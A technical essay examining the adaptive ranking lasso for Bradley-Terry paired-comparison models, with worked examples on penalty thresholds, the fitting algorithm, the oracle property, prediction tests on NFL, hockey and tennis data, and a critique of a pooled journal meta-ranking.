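### A pair judged once

For one win in one comparison, the ridge term of $10^{-4}$ that Masarotto and Varin add to the pilot fit keeps the pilot gap at about 6.6. (An infinite gap would make the weight zero, and the penalty would then have no effect on the pair.) Since $|k - n/2| = 0.5$, fusing the pair takes

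$$\lambda \approx 0.5 \times 6.6 = 3.3,$$

compared with 0.2 for 11 wins in 20. At $\lambda = 1$ the pair judged once gets a gap of 1.73, or odds of 5.6 to 1. That is more than the 1.17 for 16 wins in 20, though one judgement is obviously much weaker evidence. The weights protect gaps that the pilot estimate makes large, and this gap is large only because the data place no upper limit on it.

The result also depends heavily on the ridge term, a constant the authors picked for numerical convenience. The threshold for $\lambda$ would be 1.4 with a ridge term of $10^{-2}$ and 5.4 with $10^{-6}$. In the lecture slides *The Ranking Lasso*, Varin (2013) suggests Firth's bias correction as another way to keep the pilot estimate finite. For a single pair this adds half a win to each side, so one win in one comparison becomes 1.5 to 0.5, with a pilot gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The threshold is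 then 0.55, and $\lambda = 1$ fuses the pair. For 11 wins in 20, the correction barely changes the threshold (0.19 instead of 0.20).

The choice of pilot should rarely matter for full sports seasons, since few teams win or lose every match, but for isolated pairs judged once it determines whether the two scores are fused. All such pairs also have the same record, one win to none, so a given $\lambda$ fuses either all of them or none. A pair consisting of a good answer and gibberish is therefore treated the same as a pair of nearly identical answers, unless something other than the labels, such as the text, distinguishes the two cases.

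### More than two items

In a real ranking, the gap between two items also depends on the penalties for other pairs. Suppose A beat B in 11 of 20 matches and B beat C in 16 of 20, while A and C never met. The pilot scores of A and C differ by 1.59, and that pair is penalised too. Widening the gap between B and C therefore increases two penalties, the one for B and C and the one for A and C. At $\lambda = 1$ the gap between B and C is 1.01, compared with 1.17 without A in the data. Including C also slightly lowers the value of $\lambda$ at which A and B fuse, from 0.20 to 0.18.

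The penalty counts a gap in the ranking once for every pair with one member on each side of it. In a league of 32 teams, a gap in the middle is counted 256 times, which helps to explain why the shrinkage can be so strong. The New England Patriots' score fell from 2.59 in the maximum likelihood fit to the NFL season to 1.40 in one of the penalised fits. The effect is smaller where data are plentiful. In Varin's ranking of 51 statistics journals by citations, the top journal's score fell only from 2.13 to 2.00.

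The penalised fit can reverse the order of two items. In the college hockey data, Bowling Green was just ahead of Sacred Heart before the penalty ($-0.76$ to $-0.80$). After the penalty, Bowling Green was in a lower group, at $-0.25$, and Sacred Heart was at $-0.09$. Masarotto and Varin found only a few such changes, near the bottom of the table, and attribute them to the many pairs of teams that never played each other.

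### The algorithm

The objective is awkward to minimise directly, because each absolute value has a kink at zero and each strength appears in many of them. Masarotto and Varin therefore introduce an auxiliary variable $\theta_{ij}$ for every difference, constrained to equal $\mu_i - \mu_j$. The penalty then applies to the $\theta_{ij}$, which an algorithm can update one at a time, and the likelihood applies to the strengths.

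To enforce the constraint they use the augmented Lagrangian method, which minimises

$$-\ell(\mu) + \lambda\sum_{i<j} w^{*}_{ij}|\theta_{ij}| + \sum_{i<j}u_{ij}(\theta_{ij}-\mu_i+\mu_j) + \frac v2\sum_{i<j}(\theta_{ij}-\mu_i+\mu_j)^2.$$

The last term penalises any mismatch between $\theta_{ij}$ and the difference it stands for. On its own it would enforce the constraint only as $v$ goes to infinity, which causes numerical trouble. The multipliers $u_{ij}$ correct the remaining mismatch, so $v$ can stay moderate. The algorithm repeats these steps until the values settle:

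1. Hold the $\theta_{ij}$ fixed and update the strengths. This is a Bradley-Terry fit with a ridge penalty that pulls each difference towards a target, and standard software for logistic regression can handle it.
2. Hold the strengths fixed and update each $\theta_{ij}$ by soft-thresholding. Compute $\tilde\theta_{ij} = \mu_i-\mu_j-u_{ij}/v$, move it towards zero by $\lambda w^{*}_{ij}/v$, and set it to zero if it would cross.
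3. Add $v(\theta_{ij}-\mu_i+\mu_j)$ to each $u_{ij}$, and reset $v$ to the largest squared multiplier.

The second step produces the exact zeros. With $\lambda = 1$ and $v = 10$, a pair with a pilot gap of 0.20 has a threshold of 0.50, so a current value of 0.20 becomes zero. A pair with a pilot gap of 1.39 has a threshold of 0.07, so a current value of 1.39 becomes 1.31.

The analyst solves the problem for a sequence of $\lambda$ values, starting each run from the previous solution. The main obstacle is the number of differences, which is $k(k-1)/2$ for $k$ items. That is 496 for the NFL and 1,653 for the 58 hockey teams, but about 50 million for 10,000 items. Varin concluded that the method does not scale well enough for large applications. *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) uses general-purpose interior-point software for the version without weights, but the number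 of differences grows in the same way.

### Choosing the penalty

Masarotto and Varin choose $\lambda$ by minimising one of two standard criteria, which trade the fit against the number of parameters:

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ell + 2\,\text{df}, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ell + \log(n)\,\text{df}.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of comparisons, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of distinct groups. To be worth including, an extra group must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 under AIC, and by more than 2.8 under BIC with the 256 matches of the NFL season. AIC therefore gave nine groups and BIC seven. *Computing a consensus journal meta-ranking using paired comparisons and adaptive lasso estimators* (2015), which applies the method to journal rankings with half-win coding, also suggests using AIC.

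The groups can be very broad. One of the nine AIC groups contains 16 teams, from the Kansas City Chiefs at $-0.16$ in the maximum likelihood fit to the San Francisco 49ers at $-1.03$. That gap gives Kansas City a 70% chance of winning on neutral ground. BIC extends the same group down to the Denver Broncos at $-1.54$, whom Kansas City had a fitted 80% chance of beating. With 16 matches per team, such differences may well be noise, but the data hardly show that these teams are equal.

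The penalty also shrinks the differences between groups, so Masarotto and Varin consider an optional second stage. They keep the groups, drop the penalty, and refit the model by maximum likelihood with one score per group. This raises New England's score from 1.40 to 2.56, close to its original 2.59. They found that AIC and BIC identify the number of groups more reliably when computed from the refitted scores.

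Gertheiss and Tutz saw a similar benefit in simulations where they chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. Refitting greatly reduced the errors in grouping. They explain that without refitting, a $\lambda$ large enough to merge the right categories also shrinks the real differences and worsens the predictions, so cross-validation selects a smaller value that leaves too many categories separate. For predicting football results, however, Masarotto and Varin preferred the scores without refitting.

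If a pair is isolated and judged once, AIC computed after refitting would always fuse its two scores. Separate scores can raise the pair's log-likelihood from $\log\tfrac12$ to at most zero, and this gain of 0.69 is less than AIC's penalty of 1 for the extra parameter. BIC would do the same in any dataset with more than four judgements, so under either criterion the fitted scores for these pairs would contain no preferences.

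Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025), in *Learning when to rank*, object that lasso methods need tuning and make uncertainty hard to quantify. Their Bayesian alternative uses a prior that allows tied ranks and makes every possible number of distinct ranks equally likely, then searches for the most probable ranking given the data. Santi and Friel (2025), in *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model*, also put a prior on the groups, but they report how probable each grouping is. In data on 105 tennis players per season, their model usually finds three or four tiers among the top 100. It also gives each player's probability of belonging to each tier, so an analyst can see which ties are doubtful, which a single lasso fit does not show.

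Both alternatives still group items when there is too little evidence to separate them. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley also consider tying any two items whose scores differ by less than some small $\varepsilon$, but reject this because it ignores noise. That criticism is fair if the aim is to avoid reading meaning into noise, but $\varepsilon$, unlike $\lambda$, at least specifies how large a difference matters.

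### The oracle property

The main theoretical argument for adaptive weights is the oracle property. Under Zou's definition, a method has this property if, as the data grow, its probability of finding exactly the right set of nonzero coefficients approaches one, and its estimates of those coefficients become as precise as if an oracle had revealed in advance which coefficients were zero. For a ranking, the coefficients are the differences between strengths, so the method should recover the true groups.

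Zou proved that the adaptive lasso has this property in linear regression and, under mild further conditions, in logistic regression. The number of coefficients has to stay fixed as the data grow, and the pilot estimate has to converge to the true coefficients. With weights of one over the pilot estimate, $\lambda$ must grow without limit but more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

Those theorems concern penalties on separate coefficients, whereas the differences in a ranking depend on one another. Gertheiss and Tutz proved a version for all pairwise differences in a linear model, provided each category keeps a fixed share of the sample as it grows. *On the robustness of the generalized fused lasso to prior specifications* extends the result to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, and finds that penalising differences that are not truly zero does no harm in the limit. Failing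 to penalise differences that are zero can be more of a problem, which favours penalising all pairs. Since the Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, the result should hold for a league with a fixed set of teams that keep playing each other. It does not cover data in which every new judgement brings two new items.

The one-pair rule shows why the conditions on $\lambda$ work. If two items are exactly equal, $z^2$ keeps fluctuating around 1 however many times they meet, so a growing $\lambda$ eventually exceeds it almost every time. If they differ, $z^2$ grows in proportion to $n$ and overtakes $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = \log n$ satisfies the conditions, but a constant $\lambda$ does not. At $\lambda = 3.84$, for example, about 5% of equal pairs will get unequal scores no matter how much data there is.

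Pötscher and Schneider argue that the oracle property "carries little statistical meaning". The theorem holds each effect fixed while the sample grows, so every nonzero effect eventually becomes easy to detect. In a real sample, some effects are always small relative to the noise. With 10,000 judgements and $\lambda = \log n \approx 9.2$, under the normal approximation, the penalty fuses a true 51:49 pair about 85% of the time and a 52:48 pair about 17% of the time. An oracle would separate both. Pötscher and Schneider show that the estimates can be far from normally distributed when effects are this small, and that their worst-case error shrinks more slowly than that of the unpenalised estimate.

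They also prove that no method, including the bootstrap, can estimate the distribution of the adaptive lasso reliably for all effects close to zero. Their proof covers a simple regression model, but they expect similar problems elsewhere. This casts some doubt on Masarotto and Varin's bootstrap confidence intervals, especially for teams of nearly equal strength. For example, the penalty fuses the Baltimore Ravens and the Atlanta Falcons, and the 90% interval for the chance of a Baltimore home win against Atlanta narrows from 9–90% under maximum likelihood to 50–84% with the BIC penalty.

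Even where the oracle property holds, it guarantees ties only between scores that are exactly equal. With $\lambda = \log n$, the penalty typically separates a 52:48 pair after about 5,400 judgements and a 50.1:49.9 pair after about 3.8 million. Both separations are correct under the theorem, because neither difference is zero.

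## Whether better predictions mean correct groups

The oracle property applies only in the limit of unlimited data. For real seasons, Masarotto and Varin recommend the adaptive lasso partly because it predicts new matches better than maximum likelihood. Its predictions are better, but that alone doesn't show that its groups are correct, because fusing unequal items can also improve predictions.

Suppose two items with a small true gap $d$ have been compared $n$ times. Estimating the gap from those comparisons gives a mean squared error of about $4/n$, while setting it to zero gives $d^2$. The false tie is therefore the better prediction on average whenever $|d| < 2/\sqrt{n}$. This covers gaps up to 0.45 (a 61:39 preference) with 20 comparisons, and up to 0.2 (55:45) with 100.

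### The football test

Masarotto and Varin randomly split the 256 matches of the NFL season in half, fitted each model to one half, and scored its forecasts on the other. They did this 100 times. The score is the negative log-likelihood of the held-out results, so each match adds $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual result. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Mean score | Median score | Typical $p$ | Matches with $p$ above 50% |
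|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 139.9 | 137.3 | 34% | 59% |
| Adaptive lasso, AIC | 119.1 | 111.7 | 39% | 60% |
| Adaptive lasso, BIC | 117.2 | 109.3 | 40% | 58% |
| AIC groups, refitted | 135.2 | 131.9 | 35% | 60% |
| BIC groups, refitted | 131.6 | 127.3 | 36% | 60% |
| Coin | 88.7 | 88.7 | 50% | none |

The "typical $p$" is the geometric mean probability per match implied by the mean score. The last row follows from Masarotto and Varin's definition of the score but does not appear in their paper. Giving both teams a 50% chance in every match produces a score of $128\log 2 \approx 88.7$.

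The penalty improves the mean score by 15 or 16%, but every fitted model does worse than the coin. A different scale is unlikely to explain this. If the scores were twice the log-likelihood, for example, the coin would score 177, and 117 would be implausibly good for a model that favours the wrong team in two matches out of five.

The plain reading makes sense if the forecasts were badly overconfident. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence would score about 86. The same forecaster would do about as badly as the lasso by claiming 88%, and about as badly as maximum likelihood by claiming 93%.

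Such confidence arises when a team looks unbeaten in the training data. New England lost only two matches all season, and in about a quarter of random splits both defeats fall in the held-out half. The small ridge term keeps the team's estimated strength finite, but still puts it about 5.5 above an average opponent. Each held-out defeat then adds about 5.5 to the score, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Carolina, which won only two matches, causes the same problem in reverse. The lasso's mean scores are well above its medians, which suggests that a few splits went very badly, perhaps because the adaptive weights put a smaller penalty on large pilot gaps like these.

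Home teams won 143 of the 256 matches. A model that treated all 32 teams as equal and used only this home advantage would score about 88 and favour the right team 56% of the time. The adaptive lasso becomes this model when $\lambda$ is large enough. By this measure, a single group containing the whole league would have predicted better than the seven or nine groups that the criteria selected, even though New England (14–2) and Carolina (2–14) were clearly not equally strong.

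### How much of the gain comes from grouping

The refitted rows of the table roughly separate the effects of grouping and shrinkage, because refitting keeps the groups but undoes most of the shrinkage. Going from maximum likelihood to the refitted scores lowers the mean by 4.7 with the AIC groups and by 8.3 with the BIC groups. Restoring the shrinkage lowers it by another 16.1 and 14.4, respectively. Grouping therefore accounts for 23% of the gain under AIC and 37% under BIC, and shrinkage accounts for the rest.

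The last column of the table is consistent with this. The share of matches in which a model favoured the actual winner varies by no more than two percentage points across the five fits, or fewer than three matches in 128. The penalty hardly changed which team the model favoured, but it made the forecasts less confident. For New England at home to Kansas City, the fitted chance of a home win falls from 96% under maximum likelihood to 87% with AIC and 82% with BIC. Those two teams are far from tied, so any benefit from the less confident forecast does not come from treating them as tied.

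Even the smaller share may overstate the evidence for the groups, since merging noisy estimates reduces error whether or not the teams are equal. A comparison with scores that were shrunk but not grouped would settle the matter, but the test did not include one. If a well-tuned ridge fit had also scored 117, the groups would have added nothing to the predictions.

Masarotto and Varin's simulated seasons, which they used for their confidence intervals, give some evidence on whether the groups are stable. AIC and BIC both put Baltimore and Atlanta in the same group. The 90% interval for Baltimore's chance of beating Atlanta at home runs from 15% to 91% with AIC and from 13% to 93% with BIC, nearly as wide as under maximum likelihood. If the teams had stayed together in nearly every simulated season, the refitted chance would have depended only on home advantage and stayed between roughly 52%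 and 64%. The refits must often have separated them, so this tie is not very stable.

The 16-team group in the middle of the league is also doubtful. It runs from Kansas City to San Francisco, and the fitted model gives Kansas City a 70% chance of beating San Francisco on neutral ground. The standard error of that gap is at least about 0.7 in log-odds, so a 90% interval for this chance is at least as wide as 43% to 88%. That range includes both an even match and a clear mismatch, so an equivalence test with any sensible margin would not declare the two teams equal.

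### Shrinkage without groups

Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, tested shrinkage without groups, though on other data. They subtract $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\mu_i^2$ from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to assuming that strengths come from a normal distribution with variance $1/\lambda$. $\lambda$ then depends on how much the teams' true strengths differ.

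To estimate it, they look at couples of matches that share a team. If teams differ a lot, one that won its first match will usually win the other as well. If all teams are equal, the two results agree only half the time. With $a$ couples in which the shared team had the same result twice and $b$ in which it did not, the estimates are

$$\hat\tau = \frac{a-b}{a+b}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \frac{1-2\sin(\pi\hat\tau/2)}{\sin(\pi\hat\tau/2)}.$$

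The formula is for matches without draws or home advantage, and for the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one and gives very similar fits. If 60% of the couples agree, $\hat\tau = 0.2$ and $\hat\lambda \approx 1.2$, so strengths have a standard deviation of about 0.9. If only 52% agree, $\hat\lambda$ rises to about 14 and the standard deviation falls to 0.27. The formula replaces cross-validation, and the two gave almost identical predictions in Varin and Firth's simulations.

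Those simulations covered leagues of 20, 40 and 60 items, with between 20% and 80% of the matches used for training. The tuned ridge predicted best throughout. With 20 items and little training data, maximum likelihood did worse than a naive forecast based only on home advantage. The ridge still worked well when the true strengths had heavier tails than the normal distribution the method assumes.

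Varin and Firth then predicted the rest of each of 28 English Premier League seasons (10,640 matches in all) from its first 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 rounds. After 10 or 15 rounds, maximum likelihood very often did worse than a naive forecast based on the long-run frequency of home wins, draws and away wins. This makes the NFL scores above less surprising, because half an NFL season gives each team only about eight matches. Firth's bias correction beat maximum likelihood in every season at every stage, and the tuned ridge usually did better still, especially early on.

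Varin and Firth did not include the adaptive lasso, so these tests do not show which penalty predicts better. However, the tests show that a large improvement over maximum likelihood is possible without setting any two scores equal.

The ridge assumes that strengths follow a bell curve, which would poorly describe a league with two distinct tiers. The empirical Bayes method in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* drops this assumption. It treats the maximum likelihood scores as noisy measurements of true strengths, estimates the distribution of those strengths from the data, and replaces each score with the expected true strength given that score. If the strengths form clumps, the estimated distribution can show them, and each score moves towards the nearest clump, though nearby scores may not become equal.

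In one of that paper's simulations, the lasso on all pairwise differences was "rather disappointing", even though the setup looks ideal for a method that fuses scores. The paper suggests that a poor choice of $\lambda$ may be the reason. The simulation has 100 players, about 80 with odds-scale strengths near 4 and 20 near 8, plus noise with a standard deviation of one third. A player at 8 beats a player at 4 two times in three, while a player at 4.33 beats a player at 4 about 52% of the time. The number of comparisons ranged from 1,000 to 100,000, and empirical Bayes did particularly well at intermediate sample sizes.

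That result should not count heavily against the adaptive ranking lasso. The simulation used the plain penalty without adaptive weights, and it measured success by how well the estimated scores reproduced the true order of the players. Under that measure, a method gets credit for putting two players at 4.33 and 4 in the right order, but not for correctly judging them near-equal and fusing them. That makes it the wrong measure for a developer who wants near-equal responses to come out as ties.

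The same paper applies both methods to citations among 86 statistics and econometrics journals. BIC selected only a very small penalty, which left the top ten in the same order as maximum likelihood, and empirical Bayes swapped two neighbouring journals. The methods therefore nearly agree on the top ten, but the paper does not test predictions on held-out data, so the comparison does not show which method is more accurate.

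### Evidence that groups help

The best evidence for grouping comes from tennis. Santi and Friel compared their Bayesian model, in which players in the same group share one strength, with a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that gives every player a separate strength. Both models shrink the scores, so this is closer to the comparison missing from the football test. They estimated how well each model would predict held-out results in 23 seasons of the men's tour. The grouped model did better in every season. Its gain in log-likelihood ranged from 11 to 35, with a median of about 23, and exceeded one standard error in 87% of the seasons. One standard error is a lenient threshold for a single season, but luck is unlikely to explain better predictions in all 23.

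However, the ungrouped model was a somewhat weak baseline, because its prior fixed the spread of strengths in advance, while the grouped model could adjust to a more even season by merging players. A prior with a spread estimated from the data, as in Varin and Firth, might have narrowed the gap.

The grouped model's forecasts average over thousands of possible groupings, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. For the 2017–2018 season, which Santi and Friel chose because it was especially uncertain, the probabilities were 26% for three groups, 32% for four, 22% for five and 11% for six. The single grouping that best summarised the results had three groups, but the 95% region around it included groupings with as many as eleven. Nadal and Federer formed the top group across this range, and the uncertainty was mostly about how to divide the players below them. The model can therefore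 predict better than its rival without establishing which of the lower-ranked players are tied.

Santi and Friel checked that their method recovers the right groups, using simulated data with known groups. This is a useful test of the algorithm, but it provides little evidence about tennis, where players' strengths may well vary continuously. If they do, there are no true groups to find, and a grouping can only be a more or less convenient summary.

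Morel-Balbi and Kirkley object that the lasso's penalty constant, $\lambda$, fixes the grouping in advance. This is partly fair. For any given $\lambda$, the data still determine which items are grouped together, and $\lambda$ itself can be chosen from the data using AIC or BIC. But the two criteria gave different numbers of football groups, and neither led to an amount of shrinkage close to the one that would have predicted best.

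Bayesian methods put the assumption in the prior instead. Under Santi and Friel's prior, the expected number of groups among 105 players is about two, though many more are possible. They also describe a rival model with a "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives two strengths some chance of being exactly equal (the spike) and otherwise lets them differ freely (the slab). The analyst has to choose that chance. With these methods, at least, a reader can see when a tie comes from the prior rather than the data.

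### When most pairs never meet

Masarotto and Varin's second test used the college hockey season, in which 58 teams played 1,083 matches. Each team played between 31 and 43 matches, but 73.3% of the possible pairs never met and another 6.8% met only once.

In the same exercise with random half-seasons, the adaptive lasso predicted far better than maximum likelihood, and AIC did better than BIC. Masarotto and Varin attribute the larger advantage to grouping, which they expect to be more useful when there are many teams and an irregular schedule. Given the football results, shrinkage seems at least as likely an explanation. The penalty shrank the scores a great deal. The score of Denver, the top team, fell from 1.65 to 0.58, and rose back to 1.38 after refitting.

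The hockey groups are also broad. The second of the seven AIC groups contains 24 teams, with maximum likelihood scores from 1.10 for St Cloud State to 0.29 for Union. With the fitted allowance for ties, those scores give St Cloud State a 63% chance of beating Union on neutral ice, a 12% chance of a tie and a 25% chance of losing.

The few changes of order near the bottom of the table moved teams back towards the order of their raw records. Michigan Tech won 5 of 36 matches and Air Force won 16 of 37, yet maximum likelihood put Michigan Tech slightly ahead ($-1.03$ against $-1.27$) because it estimated Michigan Tech's opponents to be much stronger. The penalised fit put Air Force ahead ($-0.25$ against $-0.42$), and refitting widened its lead. Sacred Heart, which overtook Bowling Green, also had many more wins, 21 against 5.

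A likely reason is that teams mostly play within their own conference. Only the few matches between conferences, directly or through chains of opponents, show how much stronger one conference is than another. The penalty can therefore shrink the gaps between conferences while barely lowering the likelihood, but the many matches inside each conference keep its own teams' estimates apart. A team with a good record in a weak conference can then move above a team with a poor record in a strong one, even if the two have never met.

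## Pooling rankings when many pairs were never compared

*Computing a consensus journal meta-ranking using paired comparisons and adaptive lasso estimators*, by Laura Vana, Ronald Hochreiter and Kurt Hornik, uses the adaptive ranking lasso to merge 31 journal rankings into one. The rankings take different forms, such as an average number of citations or a set of letter grades from a business school, and most leave out journals that others include. Anyone who pools preference judgements from several sources will face much the same difficulties.

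### Merging 31 journal rankings

The study covers 58 journals in operations research and management science, all listed in Thomson Reuters' Journal Citation Reports, a database of citation statistics. Nine of the rankings are citation metrics, such as the Impact Factor. The other 22 come from Anne-Wil Harzing's Journal Quality List, which collects rankings by universities, ministries and individual researchers. Their scales differ a lot. The Danish ministry's list has two grades, while the list from the association of German-speaking business professors has six, from E to A+.

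For every pair of journals in a ranking, Vana and colleagues record which one ranks higher, counting a tie as half a win for each. This lets them combine letter grades with decimal scores, but it discards the size of every difference, so an Impact Factor of 5 against 1 counts the same as 1.01 against 1.00.

The result is 16,452 verdicts, or about ten for each of the 1,653 pairs. If every ranking had included all 58 journals, there would have been 51,243, so about two thirds are missing. The penalty $\lambda$ is chosen by AIC, and the score of one journal, *4OR*, is fixed at zero. The confidence intervals come from simulating 1,000 datasets from the fitted model and refitting the model to each one.

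The reported ranking puts the journals in 24 groups. *Management Science* is alone at the top, and the penalty shrinks its score from 3.50 to 2.98. The next four journals have maximum likelihood scores of 2.42, 2.39, 2.34 and 2.30, and the penalty sets all four to 1.93. The largest gap among them was 0.12, so the unpenalised model gives at most 53:47 odds between any two. The widest group spans 0.23, or about 56:44, whereas the big group in the middle of the football league included a 70:30 pair.

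Vana and colleagues then repeat the analysis with only the 13 rankings dated 2013.

| Journal | All 31 rankings: before penalty | All 31 rankings: after penalty | 2013 only: before penalty | 2013 only: after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Management Science* | 3.50 | 2.98 | 3.79 | 2.73 |
| *Operations Research* | 2.42 | 1.93 | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| *Mathematical Programming* | 2.39 | 1.93 | 2.53 | 1.68 |
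| *Transportation Research Part B* | 2.34 | 1.93 | 2.78 | 1.88 |
| *Journal of Operations Management* | 2.30 | 1.93 | 2.85 | 1.88 |
| *Omega* | 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.98 | 1.40 |

In the rerun, the four tied journals fall into three groups. *Operations Research* drops to a tie with *Omega*, although the unpenalised fit to all the rankings gave it a 78% chance of beating *Omega*. The paper presents the rerun as a more up-to-date picture, but the rerun also relies more heavily on cit ­metrics. All nine citation metrics are from 2013, so they make up nine of the 13 rankings in the rerun, compared with nine of 31 in the full analysis. *Operations Research* may have dropped because it does worse on citations than in surveys.

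They also describe the consensus ranking as "highly stable", which is less impressive than it sounds. Their coverage figures imply that 24 of the 58 journals, including *4OR*, appear in no ranking from before 2013. The two analyses therefore use exactly the same data on these journals, and the journals' unpenalised scores differ by at most 0.05 between the analyses.

### Missing verdicts and missing links

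The abstract credits paired comparisons with "eliminating the problem of data missingness". This is partly right, because a ranking that leaves out a journal adds no terms for that journal to the likelihood, so we don't have to guess where it would have ranked.

The model also accounts for the strength of each item's opponents, which a simple win rate does not. Suppose an item of strength 1 meets only items of strength 2, while an item of strength 0 meets only items of strength $-1$. The stronger item wins 27% of its comparisons and the weaker one wins 73%. For this reason, *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* concludes that scores based on win rates depend critically on a balanced design, and that Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood is more robust.

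Pooling works only if the comparisons that were made connect the items. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that an analyst can combine two paired-comparison studies only if they share at least one item.

One shared item is enough in principle to link two studies, but every comparison between them then depends on that item. Suppose it was compared ten times with item A from one study and ten times with item B from the other, with roughly even results. The estimated log-odds gap between the shared item and either A or B has a standard error of 0.63, and the gap between A and B has a standard error of 0.89. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) warns that estimates can become unstable when comparisons are sparse or poorly connected.

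Most pairs of teams never met in the hockey season, but the journal data should not have this problem. All 58 journals are in the Journal Citation Reports, so the Impact Factor alone should link them.

In other data, the penalty could hide the fact that some items were never compared, even indirectly. Suppose A beats B in 73% of their meetings, C beats D in 73% of theirs, and neither A nor B has been compared with C or D. The data give no information about A against C. But the small ridge term in Masarotto and Varin's pilot fit pulls all scores together, which gives the two pairs the same average. A and C both get a pilot score of 0.5, and B and D both get $-0.5$. Since the pilot gap between A and C is zero, the penalty gives that gap infinite weight and fuses their scores for any positive $\lambda$. The final table would show A and C as tied, and a reader could not tell that there was no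 evidence for the tie.

### When a source lists only what it likes

The reason verdicts are missing also matters. Fang and colleagues point out that analysts usually assume, often without saying so, that the choice of pairs is unrelated to the items' strengths. The likelihood can still be valid under some dependence. If strong teams mostly play other strong teams, for example, the odds in each match still follow the model. Dependence becomes a problem when a source uses the same judgement to decide which items to include and how to order them.

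*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) gives a small example. Items A, B and C have strengths 14, 5 and 1 on the odds scale, so the true odds are 14 to 5 for A against B and 5 to 1 for B against C. Each source ranks the items under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. It picks its favourite with probability proportional to strength, then picks the next from the remaining items in the same way. But each source publishes only its top two.

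| Pair | True odds | Lists with both items, per 1,000 (rounded) | Odds in those lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2.8 | 817 | 2.5 |
| A against C | 14 | 154 | 3.2 |
| B against C | 5 | 30 | 1.3 |

B and C appear together only when a source ranks A last, which is rare. If the source picks B first, it then picks C over A with probability 1/15. If it picks C first, it then picks B over A with probability 5/19, about four times as often. Lists that favour C over B are therefore much more likely to put A last and be included, which nearly cancels B's advantage.

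The verdicts themselves give no warning. Write $\theta_i$ for an item's strength on the odds scale and $T$ for the sum of all the strengths. A list shows $i$ followed by $j$ with probability $\frac{\theta_i}{T}\cdot\frac{\theta_j}{T-\theta_i}$, so the odds of $i$ over $j$ among the published lists are

$$\frac{T-\theta_j}{T-\theta_i}.$$

These odds multiply along a chain, as the Bradley-Terry model requires: $2.5 \times 1.27 = 3.17$. The model therefore fits them perfectly but gets the strengths wrong, putting the gap between B and C at 0.24 instead of 1.61.

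With 1,000 such lists, the standard error of that gap is about 0.18. An ordinary test at the 5% level would not separate B from C, and a similarly strict penalty would probably fuse them, even though B is five times as strong as C.

The items keep their order in this example. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that under the Plackett-Luce model, keeping only certain positions of each ranking never reverses which item of a pair wins more often. This helps someone who wants only a ranking, but not someone who wants to know which items are nearly equal, because that depends on the size of the gaps between them. The proof also relies heavily on the Plackett-Luce model, and the paper gives a different distribution in which an item that 80% of sources rank first loses every comparison that remains.

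Some gaps in data are harmless. Cattelan analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs, and 91 of them accidentally skipped the question comparing Paris and Milan. That seems unlikely to favour either university.

The omissions from the journal rankings look less random. Twenty-four journals appear in none of the earlier rankings, including the ten lowest in the consensus ranking and none of its top 15. Some may have been too new or too mathematical for a business school's list, but others were probably left out because the compilers did not think highly of them.

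*Systems & Control Letters* comes seventh in the consensus, with a score of 1.79, but only 11 of the 31 rankings include it. If the compilers of the other 20 left it out because control engineering is not their subject, the score may be fair. If they left it out because they thought it mediocre, the score comes mostly from its admirers and is too high. The likelihood is the same in both cases, so the fit can't distinguish between them.

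One remedy is to count every listed item as beating every unlisted one. In the example with three items, this recovers each source's full order and therefore the true odds. For the journals, it would unfairly count a journal as beaten whenever a source left it out because of its subject. Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012), in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, instead add an indicator for each missing comparison and model the missingness along with the preferences. They suggest that comparisons are usually missing either completely at random or for reasons connected with the missing answer.

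### One ranking is not 1,653 decisions

A ranking of all 58 journals yields 1,653 pairwise comparisons, but they are not separate decisions. If the ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C. The likelihood still treats all three comparisons as independent evidence.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) obtains independent comparisons by splitting each ranking into pairs so that no item appears in more than one. A ranking of 58 journals then yields 29 comparisons, out of 1,653 possible pairs. This discards a good deal of information, so a full ranking is worth somewhere between 29 and 1,653 independent comparisons.

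A simple case gives an idea of where. Suppose $n$ items are equally strong, so that every order is equally likely. The number of items below a given one is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to $n-1$, which has a variance of $(n^2-1)/12$. If the item's $n-1$ verdicts were independent coin flips, the variance would be only $(n-1)/4$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{n+1}{3}.$$

A full ranking of 58 items contains 1,653 pairs but only about as much information as 84 independent comparisons, a ratio of almost 20. The 31 rankings include about 30 journals on average, for which the ratio is about 10, so the published standard errors would be about three times too small. This estimate is rough because the journals are not equally strong and many of the rankings contain ties.

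The bootstrap does not correct this, because it uses the fitted model to simulate each verdict independently. A simulated ranking can therefore put A above B, B above C and C above A. Resampling whole rankings would preserve the dependence within each one, but it would still overstate the evidence somewhat. Six of the nine citation metrics use the same database, and the Vienna University of Economics and Business, the German-speaking professors' association and the University of Queensland each contribute two editions of their lists.

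In the rerun with the 2013 rankings, the *Journal of Operations Management* is 0.80 ahead of *Operations Research*. Their 95% intervals are far apart and imply a gap of more than four standard errors. If the true standard errors are three times larger, the gap may be fewer than two standard errors, and the change from the full analysis, where the two journals were tied, could be mostly noise.

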